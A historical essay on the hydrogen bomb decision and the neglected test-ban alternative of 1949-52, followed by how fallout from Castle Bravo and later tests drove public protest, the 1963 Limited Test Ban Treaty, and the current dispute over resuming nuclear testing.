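The suggestion depended on two facts about the hydrogen bomb. One was that a country might have the drawings and fuel for a bomb but could not be sure it had a working weapon without testing one. The Hiroshima bomb was simple enough to use in war without a full test, but the Super was not. York's article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes the General Advisory Committee's warning that a workable design might take many tests.

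A large test is also very hard to hide. American aircraft had picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet fission test within a week. A ten-megaton bomb releases more than 400 times as much energy as that one did, and winds carry its debris across borders. Fermi and Rabi therefore thought the pledge could work "even without control machinery". If another country came close enough to the weapon to test it, the United States would very probably detect the test.

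Each government could thus have checked a ban on large tests from outside the other's territory. This mattered because verification had been one of the main obstacles to any agreement. The American plan of 1946 had called for an elaborate international authority, and the Soviet Union had repeatedly rejected it.

McGeorge Bundy described a possible "thermonuclear test ban" in his 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. Neither government would set off a thermonuclear explosion large enough to enter the international atmosphere, but theoretical work could continue. He admitted that hindsight had supplied the details, but he thought one more discussion might have turned Fermi and Rabi's pledge into such a ban. The ban was narrower than the pledge, which also renounced development. Nobody can see development from outside, so the ban covered only explosions, which both sides could check.

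Parts of the ban would have been harder to draft than Bundy suggests. A ban on every thermonuclear reaction would have ended the booster work that Fermi and Rabi supported. A ban on only the largest explosions would have allowed that work, and York thinks it would eventually have led to the ideas behind the hydrogen bomb. Bundy's wording also leaves out underground explosions. That gap hardly mattered in 1950, because nobody contained a nuclear test underground until 1957, but it would have mattered later. The ban would probably have delayed the weapon for some years rather than prevented it.

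### The option Truman did not see

Bundy thinks Truman chose rightly among the options he had, but objects that a test ban was not one of them. Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and his advisers could only say yes. If a test ban had been an option, they could have added that the Russians could not be sure they had a working bomb without a test that the Americans would detect.

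Those who wanted the hydrogen bomb had no use for the idea of a test ban, and neither did Conant and Oppenheimer, who wanted to renounce the bomb unconditionally. In The New York Review of Books, a review of Bundy's later book calls the idea the "neglected alternative" for that reason. No single person kept it from the president, but Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi and Rabi to explain it.

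Oppenheimer probably understood the test-ban proposal best, but in the autumn of 1949 he warned George Kennan that any plan less strict than the American one of 1946 would cause too much dispute inside the government to be ready in time. He, Acheson and Lilienthal had been the main figures behind the 1946 plan, and the Soviet rejection had affected all of them. Truman's naval aide had suggested that men such as Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant help the three-member committee advising the president. Instead, less eminent officials did the work and kept to their own agencies' agendas. The test ban involved both the technical question of detection and the political question of what Moscow and Congress would accept, so no agency was responsible for it.

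Bundy slightly overstates how few choices Truman had, since the president knew that Strauss and Dean wanted to negotiate first. But the talks they proposed were so broad that they would have revived the old dispute over inspection. Truman never had a proposal narrow enough to verify from outside Soviet territory.

Proposing a test ban might also have been easier to defend at home than giving up the bomb unilaterally. Polls in early 1950 showed wide support for trying to negotiate, and a president who tried and failed could still have gone ahead with the bomb after losing only a few months.

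Bundy was struck that neither the American nor the Soviet government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. He did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban or that one would have lasted. Nor did he claim that a world without thermonuclear warheads would have been better in every way, since he thought some of them helped a moderate policy of deterrence.

### The panel of 1952

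A test ban could prevent the hydrogen bomb only if it came before the first successful test. According to Bundy, the only person after Fermi and Rabi to see this and act on it was Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war. Bush took up the idea early in 1952, when the United States had a promising design and planned to test it that autumn.

Bush had an official platform as a member of the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, which Acheson's State Department convened in the spring of 1952. The other members were Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency, Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and John Dickey of Dartmouth College. Bundy became the panel's executive secretary, though his 1982 essay does not mention it.

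The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) show Bush suggesting on 6 May that the United States could promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. Americans would then learn whether the Soviets kept their word without having to inspect Soviet territory. Bush offered this as an illustration, not a firm proposal. Unlike Fermi and Rabi, he was treating the ban as an easy way to test Soviet good faith.

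John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected at once. The American position at the United Nations was that disclosure and verification had to come first in any disarmament plan. If the United States now offered an agreement without inspectors, people might conclude that inspectors were unnecessary. The ban was workable because a test would be visible without inspectors, which Ferguson did not dispute, but he worried that offering such a ban would weaken the American bargaining position on everything else. The participants nevertheless agreed that the idea deserved careful study, as did two suggestions from Dulles. He proposed that each side open a single factory or arms installation to neutral inspectors and that each watch the other's next atomic test.

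In June the panel heard outside experts, whom the minutes do not name. Bundy (1952), in *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy*, enclosed those minutes and warned that they made the discussion look more definite than it had been. An expert on the Soviet Union saw no reason to postpone larger weapons, because he thought it clear that Moscow would go ahead in any case. A scientist disagreed, saying that American success would greatly stimulate the Soviet programme and that he doubted the Soviet Union would necessarily have proceeded without it. He thought the hydrogen bomb was possibly more a weapon of horror than one that could decide a war, so a government might have less reason to want it.

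The panel also thought verification could tolerate some error. Five years earlier, people had thought that two or three hidden bombs might decide a war. By 1952, stockpiles were growing, and the panel believed a small number of hidden bombs would no longer be decisive, so an agreement had to catch only large-scale cheating. A thermonuclear test ban would have met that standard far more easily than a limit on fission bombs, because a government can store fission bombs in a small building.

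After further meetings that summer, the panel recommended trying to prevent the first test, due on 1 November, and to ban all thermonuclear testing. According to Galison and Bernstein, Acheson had not expected this. The panel argued that nobody could develop the hydrogen bomb without tests, that the United States would be safer if nobody did, and that a Soviet-American agreement might still be possible before the first explosion. The safety argument had some force even for a country that was ahead. One of the June witnesses had told the panel that the United States was unusually vulnerable, since one improved fission bomb could already destroy any American city except the very largest.

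The panel found no support in Washington. Acheson and the military leaders wanted the strategic and political power they expected from the bomb. Even Henry Smyth, who had opposed the Super in 1949, was now considering how to exploit the test for psychological effect. Bush made his case to Acheson in person, but Acheson would not try to stop a project that had so much technical success and political support. Bundy thinks Acheson was almost surely right that nobody could have stopped it by then.

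A ban was harder to argue for in the autumn of 1952 than it had been in 1949. In 1949 the United States did not know how to build a hydrogen bomb, so by agreeing to a ban it would have given up only the possibility of having one. By the autumn of 1952 it had a design and a device nearly ready to fire, and it was fighting a war in Korea. A ban might have appealed to Moscow because it would have stopped the country that was ahead, but for the same reason it was certainly unattractive to Washington.

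No one presented the panel's case to Truman, but he did consider the date because the test was scheduled for three days before a presidential election. Bundy writes that Truman rejected a suggestion to wait because he thought a delay would let politics affect national security. Galison and Bernstein write that he tried to postpone the test until after the vote, but gave up when advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission said that even a short delay would be too wasteful. In both accounts, the only postponement the White House discussed was for a few days and was unrelated to an agreement.

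### York's alternative histories

Officials in 1950 and 1952 assumed that waiting was dangerous. Herbert York tested that assumption in 1975 by working out what might have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had not. In both of his alternative histories, American scientists follow the rest of the committee's advice by improving fission bombs and continuing with the booster. They begin an urgent hydrogen bomb programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953.

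| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| Soviet 400-kiloton bomb, partly fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First full American hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
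| First full Soviet hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York reasons that the Soviet test of 1953 would not have upset the balance, because the United States would already have had a fission bomb at least as powerful. American analysts would have recognised at once that the explosion was partly thermonuclear. The American programme that followed would have had wider support than Truman's had in 1950, as well as faster computers and results from the booster test of 1951. York therefore thinks it would have taken no longer than the real one, and probably less time.

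York's two histories differ only in the date of the Soviet test. York thinks the American test of November 1952 helped Soviet designers by showing them that a much better kind of bomb was possible, and its fallout may also have contained clues about the design. Without that help, he expects they would have needed several more years. In the worst plausible case, they need no help and test that kind of bomb in November 1955, within months of the Americans. York considers a gap of a few months unimportant because it usually takes years to get from a first test to a large number of weapons. American officials in 1952 expected to wait about 18 months before even the first thermonuclear weapons could enter the stockpile.

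York also considered a better outcome possible, in which both countries discovered the design only after Eisenhower and Khrushchev had come to power. He thought they were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin were, and might have agreed to stop. He put the odds of this well below even, but thought the chance was worth a small risk.

York argues that even if all the dates were wrong and the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb first, the United States could have relied on its stock of fission bombs, but he gives no figures for that stock. Wellerstein puts the 1955 stockpiles at 3,057 American weapons and 200 Soviet ones, and adds that the United States had long-range bombers and bases close to Soviet territory. He doubts that American leaders would have lost confidence in their ability to deter an attack, even if only the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb.

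Wellerstein finds the exercise broadly convincing but questions whether the dates can be moved so freely. Teller and Ulam found the working design in 1951 while preparing a thermonuclear experiment that was itself a response to the first Soviet bomb. Without Truman's programme they might not have found it then, but it is unclear how much the programme sped up the discovery. If Hans Bethe was right that the design came from an unpredictable inspiration, York cannot know that a second programme would have found it by April 1956. The Soviet dates are also uncertain, because historians still disagree about when and how Soviet designers reached the idea. Soviet accounts also say that Soviet scientists bungled their analysis of the fallout from the American test, which weakens one of York's two reasons for expecting a delay.

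York's histories also depend on the Soviet test of August 1953, which gives the Americans more than two years' notice of the full hydrogen bomb. A government that meant to cheat on a test ban would have had good reason to skip such a test. Truman's programme took 33 months from his announcement to the explosion of November 1952. If the Soviet Union had broken a ban without warning in November 1955, the United States, working at the same pace, would have needed until the summer of 1958 to follow. This is worse than York's worst case, although it assumes that the Soviet designers could have succeeded at their first attempt. In the meantime, the United States would have had to rely on its fission stockpile, which on Wellerstein's figures would probably have been enough to protect it.

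Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011) quotes the preface to York's book on the arms race, in which he blames American policies for making the race faster than the country's own security required. York later worked for a complete test ban under President Carter, and Bundy's essay ends with a plea for one. Both men wanted their readers to draw a lesson from 1949, which is a reason to check their assumptions. The technical argument holds up fairly well. The political one is weaker, since Bundy himself thought no president could have explained away a Soviet lead that American restraint seemed to have caused.

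### What Moscow would have done

The Soviet Union began exploring a hydrogen bomb before Truman decided to pursue one. In October 1945 Soviet intelligence wanted to ask the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about a superbomb. In June 1948, more than a year before the first Soviet fission test, the physicist Igor Tamm received orders to help study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. His group included Andrei Sakharov, who became one of the bomb's main designers. Bundy found no sign of Soviet hesitation at any stage.

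Sakharov thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. In a passage that EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes, he wrote that the Soviet side would have seen any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity". Either way, it would have kept working on the bomb, to avoid the trap or to exploit the stupidity. Sakharov had worked on the programme and had no wish to flatter the Soviet government. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* adds that Soviet leaders needed no persuading to build the bomb, and that Sakharov later described his own position at the time as almost a mirror image of Teller's.

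Sakharov's judgement is strong evidence against the hope of the committee's majority that the United States could restrain others by example. It is weaker evidence against a test ban, because he was writing about a country that gives up the weapon, whereas a ban would have bound the United States only as long as the Soviet Union did not test. Stalin could have accepted a ban without trusting or admiring the Americans, if he decided that a test was not worth the American programme that would follow it. Nobody offered him a ban, and Sakharov, a scientist in his twenties when the Soviet work began, was in no position to know how he would have responded.

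The origin of Tamm's group gives some reason to doubt that the Soviet government would have gone ahead whatever the Americans did. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, the information from the spy Klaus Fuchs was so elaborate that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort and strengthened their own project in response. But that American programme hardly existed. Leaders who misread the evidence that badly might also have suspected that a test ban hid a secret American programme.

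A ban would have required the Soviet Union to detect American tests as well. If its scientists did mishandle the fallout analysis in 1952, their methods were less reliable than the American ones. But the United States would have had great trouble keeping a multimegaton explosion in the Pacific secret. It tried to impose a news blackout on the November 1952 test and failed.

### Whether the weapon was inevitable

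The evidence supports calling the hydrogen bomb inevitable if that means no single country could have prevented it. The Soviet programme had its own scientists and momentum, and it was under way before the United States decided to develop the bomb. People who call the bomb inevitable may also mean that the American and Soviet governments could not have stopped it together, but this is unknown because the two governments never tried.

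The American and Soviet hydrogen bombs, built within three years of each other, are not independent evidence that anyone who tried would have succeeded. The Soviet Union had information from Fuchs and knew from November 1952 that success was possible. The later British, Chinese and French bombs are not independent evidence either. The physicists who knew the American work best disagreed about how easily it might have failed. Galison and Bernstein quote a memorandum of May 1952 in which Bethe wrote that the discovery "came about by a series of accidents". He thought the discouraging calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist except Teller to give up.

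Teller disagreed, but in an October 1945 letter to Fermi he allowed that scientists could "retard [the bomb's] completion by some years". Such a delay would have put the first American test, held in November 1952, after Stalin's death in March 1953.

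## How fallout produced the test ban

Vannevar Bush and the other members of the 1952 panel secretly discussed a test ban that they hoped would stop the hydrogen bomb. The ban that governments signed in 1963 grew instead out of a public argument about radioactive fallout, which tests were spreading over people thousands of miles away, many of them in countries without nuclear weapons.

### Castle Bravo

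On 1 March 1954 American scientists exploded a device called Shrimp on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which the United States administered for the United Nations. The Mike device of 1952 had used liquid deuterium, which needed a refrigeration plant. Shrimp used a solid compound of lithium and deuterium and weighed about 23,500 pounds, so an aircraft could carry a bomb of its type. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it released 15.

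Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the error to the fuel. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which turns into helium and tritium when it absorbs a neutron. Most accounts hold that the designers treated the rest, lithium-7, as almost inert. But the very fast neutrons from fusion also split lithium-7, producing extra tritium that fused with the deuterium. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), exactly how the miscalculation happened is still classified.

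Shrimp's yield caused the disaster only because the bomb exploded at the surface. The fireball dug a crater more than a mile wide and lifted pulverised coral into the cloud. Radioactive atoms stuck to the coral, and the heavier grains fell within hours. Wellerstein explains in *Atomic Tuna* (Distillations, 2026) that the Atomic Energy Commission had expected such a hot cloud to carry its radioactivity so high that the particles would take weeks or months to come down. The most dangerous substances would have decayed on the way. Officials blamed a shift in the wind, but a much later government study concluded that the explosion had thrown up debris like a volcano and dropped it nearby.

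Fallout covered about 7,000 square miles. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the device, gives the same figure. In February 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged that people in the contaminated area might have needed to leave or take shelter to survive.

About five hours after the explosion, white powder began to fall on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll 110 miles away. Some islanders took it for snow, played in it and ate it. American forces took two days to evacuate 236 islanders and 28 of their own servicemen. According to Brookings, 665 Marshall Islanders received too much radiation.

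On 20 April representatives of the islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests. If that was impossible, they asked for precautions, safety instruction and compensation. In reply, the United States called these requests "eminently reasonable" but maintained that the tests served general peace and security. It also assured the islanders that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on their health. Within ten years doctors were finding thyroid tumours in people who had been children on Rongelap.

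### The Lucky Dragon and the tuna

The Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23, was fishing a little over 80 miles east of Bikini, 14 miles outside the zone that the US Navy had closed to shipping. The zone was meant to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. Gritty ash fell on the deck for hours. When the boat reached its home port on 14 March, the men had blistered skin and their hair was falling out. Researchers later estimated their exposure at 290 roentgens, when the Atomic Energy Commission's limit for its own staff was 3.9.

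Lewis Strauss, now the commission's chairman, suggested that caustic coral dust had burned the men and that the boat must have entered the danger zone. Privately, he suspected the boat was a Soviet spy ship. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Brookings attributes his death to acute radiation poisoning, while the National Security Archive describes a liver disease that the radiation may have aggravated. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan two million dollars without admitting liability.

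By then the alarm had spread beyond the crew. The biophysicist Yasushi Nishiwaki took a radiation meter to the fish market in Osaka. An ordinary fish gave 20 or 30 counts a minute, but some of the boat's tuna gave 2,000, and one reading reached 60,000. Shoppers stopped buying fish, and the authorities tested every boat that had been near the test area. By the end of June they had destroyed more than 400,000 pounds of tuna.

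American officials replied that ocean currents would make the radioactivity harmless within a few miles and undetectable within 500. Japan's Fisheries Agency sent 22 scientists to check. They found high readings 350 miles from Bikini and significant ones thousands of miles away. Currents had concentrated the radioactive material instead of diluting it, and plankton had passed it up the food chain to the tuna. At the end of the year, under American pressure, the Japanese government raised the limit for radioactivity in fish to five times its previous level and stopped the inspections. The market recovered, although Distillations quotes the historian Toshihiro Higuchi as saying the contamination continued.

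The commission could keep the yield and design of its bombs secret, but it could not stop people from measuring the fallout that landed on them. Fallout gave fishmongers, local health officers and mothers reading about milk a direct interest in a subject that a few dozen officials had kept to themselves. Women's groups in Tokyo's Suginami district helped launch a petition against hydrogen bombs that gathered more than 30 million signatures by the summer of 1955.

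On 2 April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on tests while negotiators worked on wider disarmament. President Eisenhower complained to his advisers that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers, and warmongers". The Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium on 30 April. They believed the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union by an uncertain margin, which Moscow could wipe out by breaking the agreement. They conceded that a moratorium might bring political benefits but thought these would be short-lived.

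### From Nishiwaki's samples to Pugwash

Nishiwaki toured Europe that summer and gave his measurements to Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in London who had left the wartime bomb project. Japanese scientists had found uranium-237 in the ash. This isotope forms when a very fast neutron knocks another neutron out of ordinary uranium, so a large amount suggested that fusion neutrons had struck a great deal of uranium. Rotblat worked out that the bomb had three stages. A fission explosion started the fusion, and the fusion neutrons then split atoms in a surrounding uranium shell. Much of the yield therefore came from fission, which produces most of the radioactivity, although supporters of the hydrogen bomb had presented it as cleaner for its power than the Hiroshima bomb.

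Rotblat's finding alarmed the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote a statement and asked eminent scientists to sign it. Albert Einstein signed it a week before he died in April 1955. Russell presented the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in London that July with eleven signatories, most of them Nobel laureates. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, with most people dying slowly from radioactive dust. The signatories asked governments to give up war itself, as Jaspers also wanted, rather than rely on a ban, because they assumed that governments would build the bombs again once war broke out.

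The manifesto called for a conference of scientists. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The Pugwash conferences became a regular private channel between scientists on both sides. In 1962 American and Soviet participants jointly proposed placing sealed automatic instruments, or "black boxes", on each other's territory to record earth tremors. Their governments took up the idea but could not agree on the details.

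The American chemist Linus Pauling campaigned publicly for a narrower goal, an end to bomb tests. In May 1957 he and two colleagues in St. Louis, the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon, drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop them. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a version with more than 9,000 signatures from over 40 countries. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of those who had helped him collect signatures. Pauling, who unlike Oppenheimer had no security clearance to lose, refused to name them.

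### Strontium-90 in baby teeth

Pauling's appeal relied heavily on strontium-90, a product of fission that loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. It settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and children drink the cows' milk. Because strontium behaves chemically like calcium, the children's bodies build it into their bones and teeth. The Atomic Energy Commission had begun a secret worldwide survey of strontium-90 in human bones in 1953, but bones were hard to obtain because they had to be taken from dead bodies.

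In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed collecting baby teeth instead. A baby tooth takes up most of its minerals before birth and in the first year of life, so it preserves a record of fallout from that period. That December the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis, began a survey led by the physician Louise Reiss, working with the city's two dental schools. Parents sent each tooth with a card that gave the child's date of birth, the places where mother and child had lived, and the kind of milk the baby had drunk. The child received a badge. Because one tooth contained too little strontium-90 to measure reliably, the laboratory analysed batches of teeth from children with similar histories.

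The first results, which Reiss published in *Science* in November 1961, showed that strontium-90 in teeth rose with year of birth through the early 1950s. The survey had collected about 320,000 teeth when it ended in 1970. Children born around 1963 had roughly 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. That ratio sounds worse than it is because the 1950 level was almost zero. The survey proved that fallout entered the bodies of children in the American Midwest, but it did not measure whether they became ill.

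### Whether small doses do harm

Nobody disputed that a large dose of radiation causes burns, cancer or death. The dispute was over whether the very small doses received by people far from a test did any harm. The body might repair slight damage, so that harm begins only above a threshold, or harm might stay proportional to dose all the way down to zero. The geneticist Hermann Muller had found no safe dose in his work on mutations in fruit flies, and in 1957 the biologist Edward Lewis argued that leukaemia followed the same pattern.

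If harm is proportional to dose, the expected number of deaths is

N × d × r,

where N is the number of people, d the average dose and r the risk of a fatal cancer per unit of dose. The United Nations committee on radiation later estimated that the average dose from atmospheric tests peaked in 1963 at about 0.1 millisievert a year, against roughly 2.4 from natural sources. With a present-day risk estimate of 5 per cent per sievert, each person's chance of dying from that year's dose was 1 in 200,000. For a world population of three billion, that comes to 15,000 deaths.

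The Atomic Energy Commission emphasized the risk to each individual, while its critics emphasized the total harm. Willard Libby, a chemist on the commission, wrote in 1957 that the danger was extremely small compared with others that people accept every day. Edward Teller compared it to being an ounce overweight. Pauling multiplied the individual risk by the number of people exposed and warned of thousands of deaths from leukaemia. In 1958 Andrei Sakharov did a similar calculation for radioactive carbon and estimated that each megaton would eventually claim about 10,000 victims. This carbon forms when neutrons strike nitrogen in the air, even if the bomb involves little fission, so his argument also applied to the "clean" bombs that Teller hoped to develop.

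The commission was right that fallout added little to the dose most people received. In 1956 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that Americans would receive about 0.1 roentgen from fallout over 30 years if tests continued at the recent rate, and about 3 from medical X-rays. But it also concluded that any dose, however small, could cause genetic damage. The commission also made mistakes, all of which made fallout seem safer than it was. Libby assumed that debris would stay in the stratosphere for about ten years and come down evenly around the world. Measurements released in 1959 showed that it came down much faster, and most heavily in the northern temperate zone, where most people lived.

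Doses also varied widely around the average. Iodine-131, which decays within weeks, collects in the thyroid, and children downwind of the Nevada tests drank it in fresh milk. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that it might cause between 10,000 and 75,000 thyroid cancers in the United States. The proportional rule for low doses is still disputed, but evidence for it has grown. In a 2023 *BMJ* study of about 310,000 nuclear workers, David Richardson and colleagues found that cancer deaths rose with dose even below a career total of 100 millisieverts. Most people received far less than that from fallout, and no study could detect 15,000 extra deaths among the many millions from cancer.

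The moral disagreement over fallout did not depend on how many people it harmed. People accept an X-ray because it may help them, but a child in St. Louis or Osaka did not benefit from the strontium in their bones and had no choice about it. President Kennedy later conceded that the number of victims might seem small, but said that "this is not a natural health hazard, and it is not a statistical issue".

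Fallout from tests caused harm short of catastrophe, and the campaign against it developed much as the campaign against bursting boilers had. Much of the pressure for the first test ban treaty came from this more ordinary harm, which is a problem for the claim that the hydrogen bomb led to restraint because it threatened catastrophe.

### Detecting tests from a distance

Public pressure could make governments want an agreement, but they still needed a way to verify compliance. In July and August 1958, experts from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work this out. They agreed that a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships would have a good chance of detecting explosions down to about 5 kilotons, provided inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious events.

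Underground tests were especially hard to monitor because a sealed test releases no debris and produces only a tremor. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while an earthquake usually pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so experts can tell them apart using distant instruments if the signal is strong enough. In 1958 the experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of 1957. Further American tests in the autumn of 1958 showed that the first movement of the ground was harder to read than they had assumed. The United States now estimated that the proposed network would be reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more.

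In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter raised a second problem, known as decoupling. A bomb that explodes in a large underground cavity shakes the surrounding rock much less, and Latter calculated that the signal might shrink 300-fold. American critics of a test ban emphasized this possibility. The largest reduction measured so far is 70-fold, in a salt dome, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

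As confidence in the instruments weakened, inspections became more important, and the two governments could not agree on how many to allow. The United States at first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory but had come down to seven by early 1963. Khrushchev offered two or three and believed American officials had told him that would be enough. He feared that inspectors would spy, and Kennedy was worried that the Senate would reject a treaty with too few inspections.

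### The moratorium and the 50-megaton test

The day after the Geneva experts finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year while diplomats negotiated. The three nuclear powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, hurried to finish their test series first. The United States held 77 tests in 1958, more than in the previous four years combined. The Soviet Union held its last two tests in the first days of November, and then none of the three tested for almost three years.

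The moratorium had no treaty and no inspectors. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound by it but would give notice before testing again. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May, and the summit that was to discuss a test ban collapsed. In July 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would resume. Sakharov passed him a note of protest, and Khrushchev rebuked him at dinner for meddling in politics.

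The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out almost 60 tests by the end of the year. On 30 October an aircraft dropped a 50-megaton bomb. Its design allowed for 100 megatons, but the builders replaced uranium in the outer layers with lead, which halved the yield and greatly reduced the fallout. The fireball also never touched the ground, so the test did much less radiological harm than Castle Bravo, which had less than a third of its yield. The explosion had little military use, and Khrushchev wanted it mainly as a threat.

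The end of the moratorium partly supports the case for a test ban that both sides could check from outside. The Soviet Union could not hide its new tests, as Fermi and Rabi had predicted in 1949 for large explosions. But it had prepared them in secret, whereas the United States, which resumed small underground tests within two weeks, needed until April 1962 to begin a new atmospheric series. The two countries and their allies exploded 178 devices in 1962, more than in any other year. In the United States, strontium-90 in milk rose again, and the group Women Strike for Peace organised marches in dozens of cities.

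### The treaty of 1963

By then a treaty had become easier to negotiate. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Soviet relations with China, which was building its own bomb, were getting worse. Norman Cousins, the editor who had called for world government in 1945, carried messages between the two leaders. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Three weeks later Khrushchev offered a treaty that left out underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days.

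Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the main obstacle to agreement. Each side could detect explosions in the air, under water and, with somewhat more difficulty, in space on its own, so the treaty needed no inspectors and the dispute over whether to allow seven inspection visits or three no longer mattered. The omission also suited the weapons laboratories, which wanted to go on testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only on conditions that included an ambitious underground test programme and readiness to resume atmospheric tests. Sealed underground tests put little fallout into milk, so the partial ban also addressed the complaint that had brought most of the public into the debate. The treaty does forbid an underground explosion if its debris spreads beyond the borders of the country that sets it off.

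In a television address on 26 July, Kennedy said the treaty would reduce tension, end the dangers of fallout, help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and slow the arms race. Fallout was one of several reasons for the treaty, and fear after the Cuban crisis was another. Los Alamos National Laboratory says only that the outcry over Castle Bravo contributed to the treaty, which seems about right. Protest put tests on the agenda and helped determine which tests the two governments banned, though it did not force them to agree in 1958 or 1961. Reiss's husband, also a physician, told senators about the tooth survey before they approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

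The table counts nuclear tests by all countries. Published tallies differ slightly, mainly because they count joint tests differently. The table splits the tests at the end of 1962 because the three original signatories held no atmospheric tests after that.

| | To the end of 1962 | From 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| In the air, under water or in space | 459 | 69 |
| Underground | 91 | 1,437 |
| All tests | 550 | 1,506 |

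France and China did not sign the treaty, and they conducted all 69 of the later tests that were not underground, the last in China in 1980. Strontium-90 in milk began to fall within a few years, and by the end of the century the average yearly radiation dose from past tests was about a twentieth of its 1963 peak. The treaty was therefore a considerable success for public health, but it did very little to limit weapons. The United States averaged about 17 tests a year before 1963 and about 24 a year from then until 1992. American and Soviet designers used underground tests to develop the compact warheads that let one missile carry several bombs. The treaty may even have made this easier, because their test programmes attracted much less protest once they stopped contaminating milk.

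### The comprehensive treaty and the instruction of October 2025

The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and Britain in 1991. Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992, and France and China stopped testing in 1996. That September the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the usual negotiating forum had required unanimity and failed to reach it.

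The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Only the three states that never signed are known to have tested nuclear devices since 1996, and the most recent known test was in 2017.

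American laboratories now check their warheads with computer models and with subcritical experiments, in which nuclear material never starts a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty allows these experiments, and the laboratories had conducted 34 of them by August 2025. The United States has more data from old tests and better computers than its rivals, so opponents of new tests argue that a general return to testing would help Russia and China most.

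On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries, beginning immediately. PBS's *Trump's remarks on nuclear testing upend decades of U.S. policy* notes that the Energy Department, not the military, maintains the warheads and has run the tests. Within days Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he did not expect nuclear explosions (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*).

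Supporters of President Trump's order to resume nuclear testing believe other countries already test in secret. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, cites six State Department reports that describe covert Russian and Chinese testing. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for others with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

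The public evidence does not settle whether the accusation is true. The treaty organisation's monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more anywhere, a tenth of the threshold the Geneva experts hoped for in 1958, and much smaller ones at some known test sites. Liang reports that the organisation recorded two very small tremors twelve seconds apart on that day, both far weaker than a 500-ton explosion would cause, and could not determine their cause. A Norwegian seismic institute could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. DiNanno said China had used decoupling, which might reduce the signal by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock like that of the Chinese test site. Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but it still needs ratification by several states, including the United States and China.

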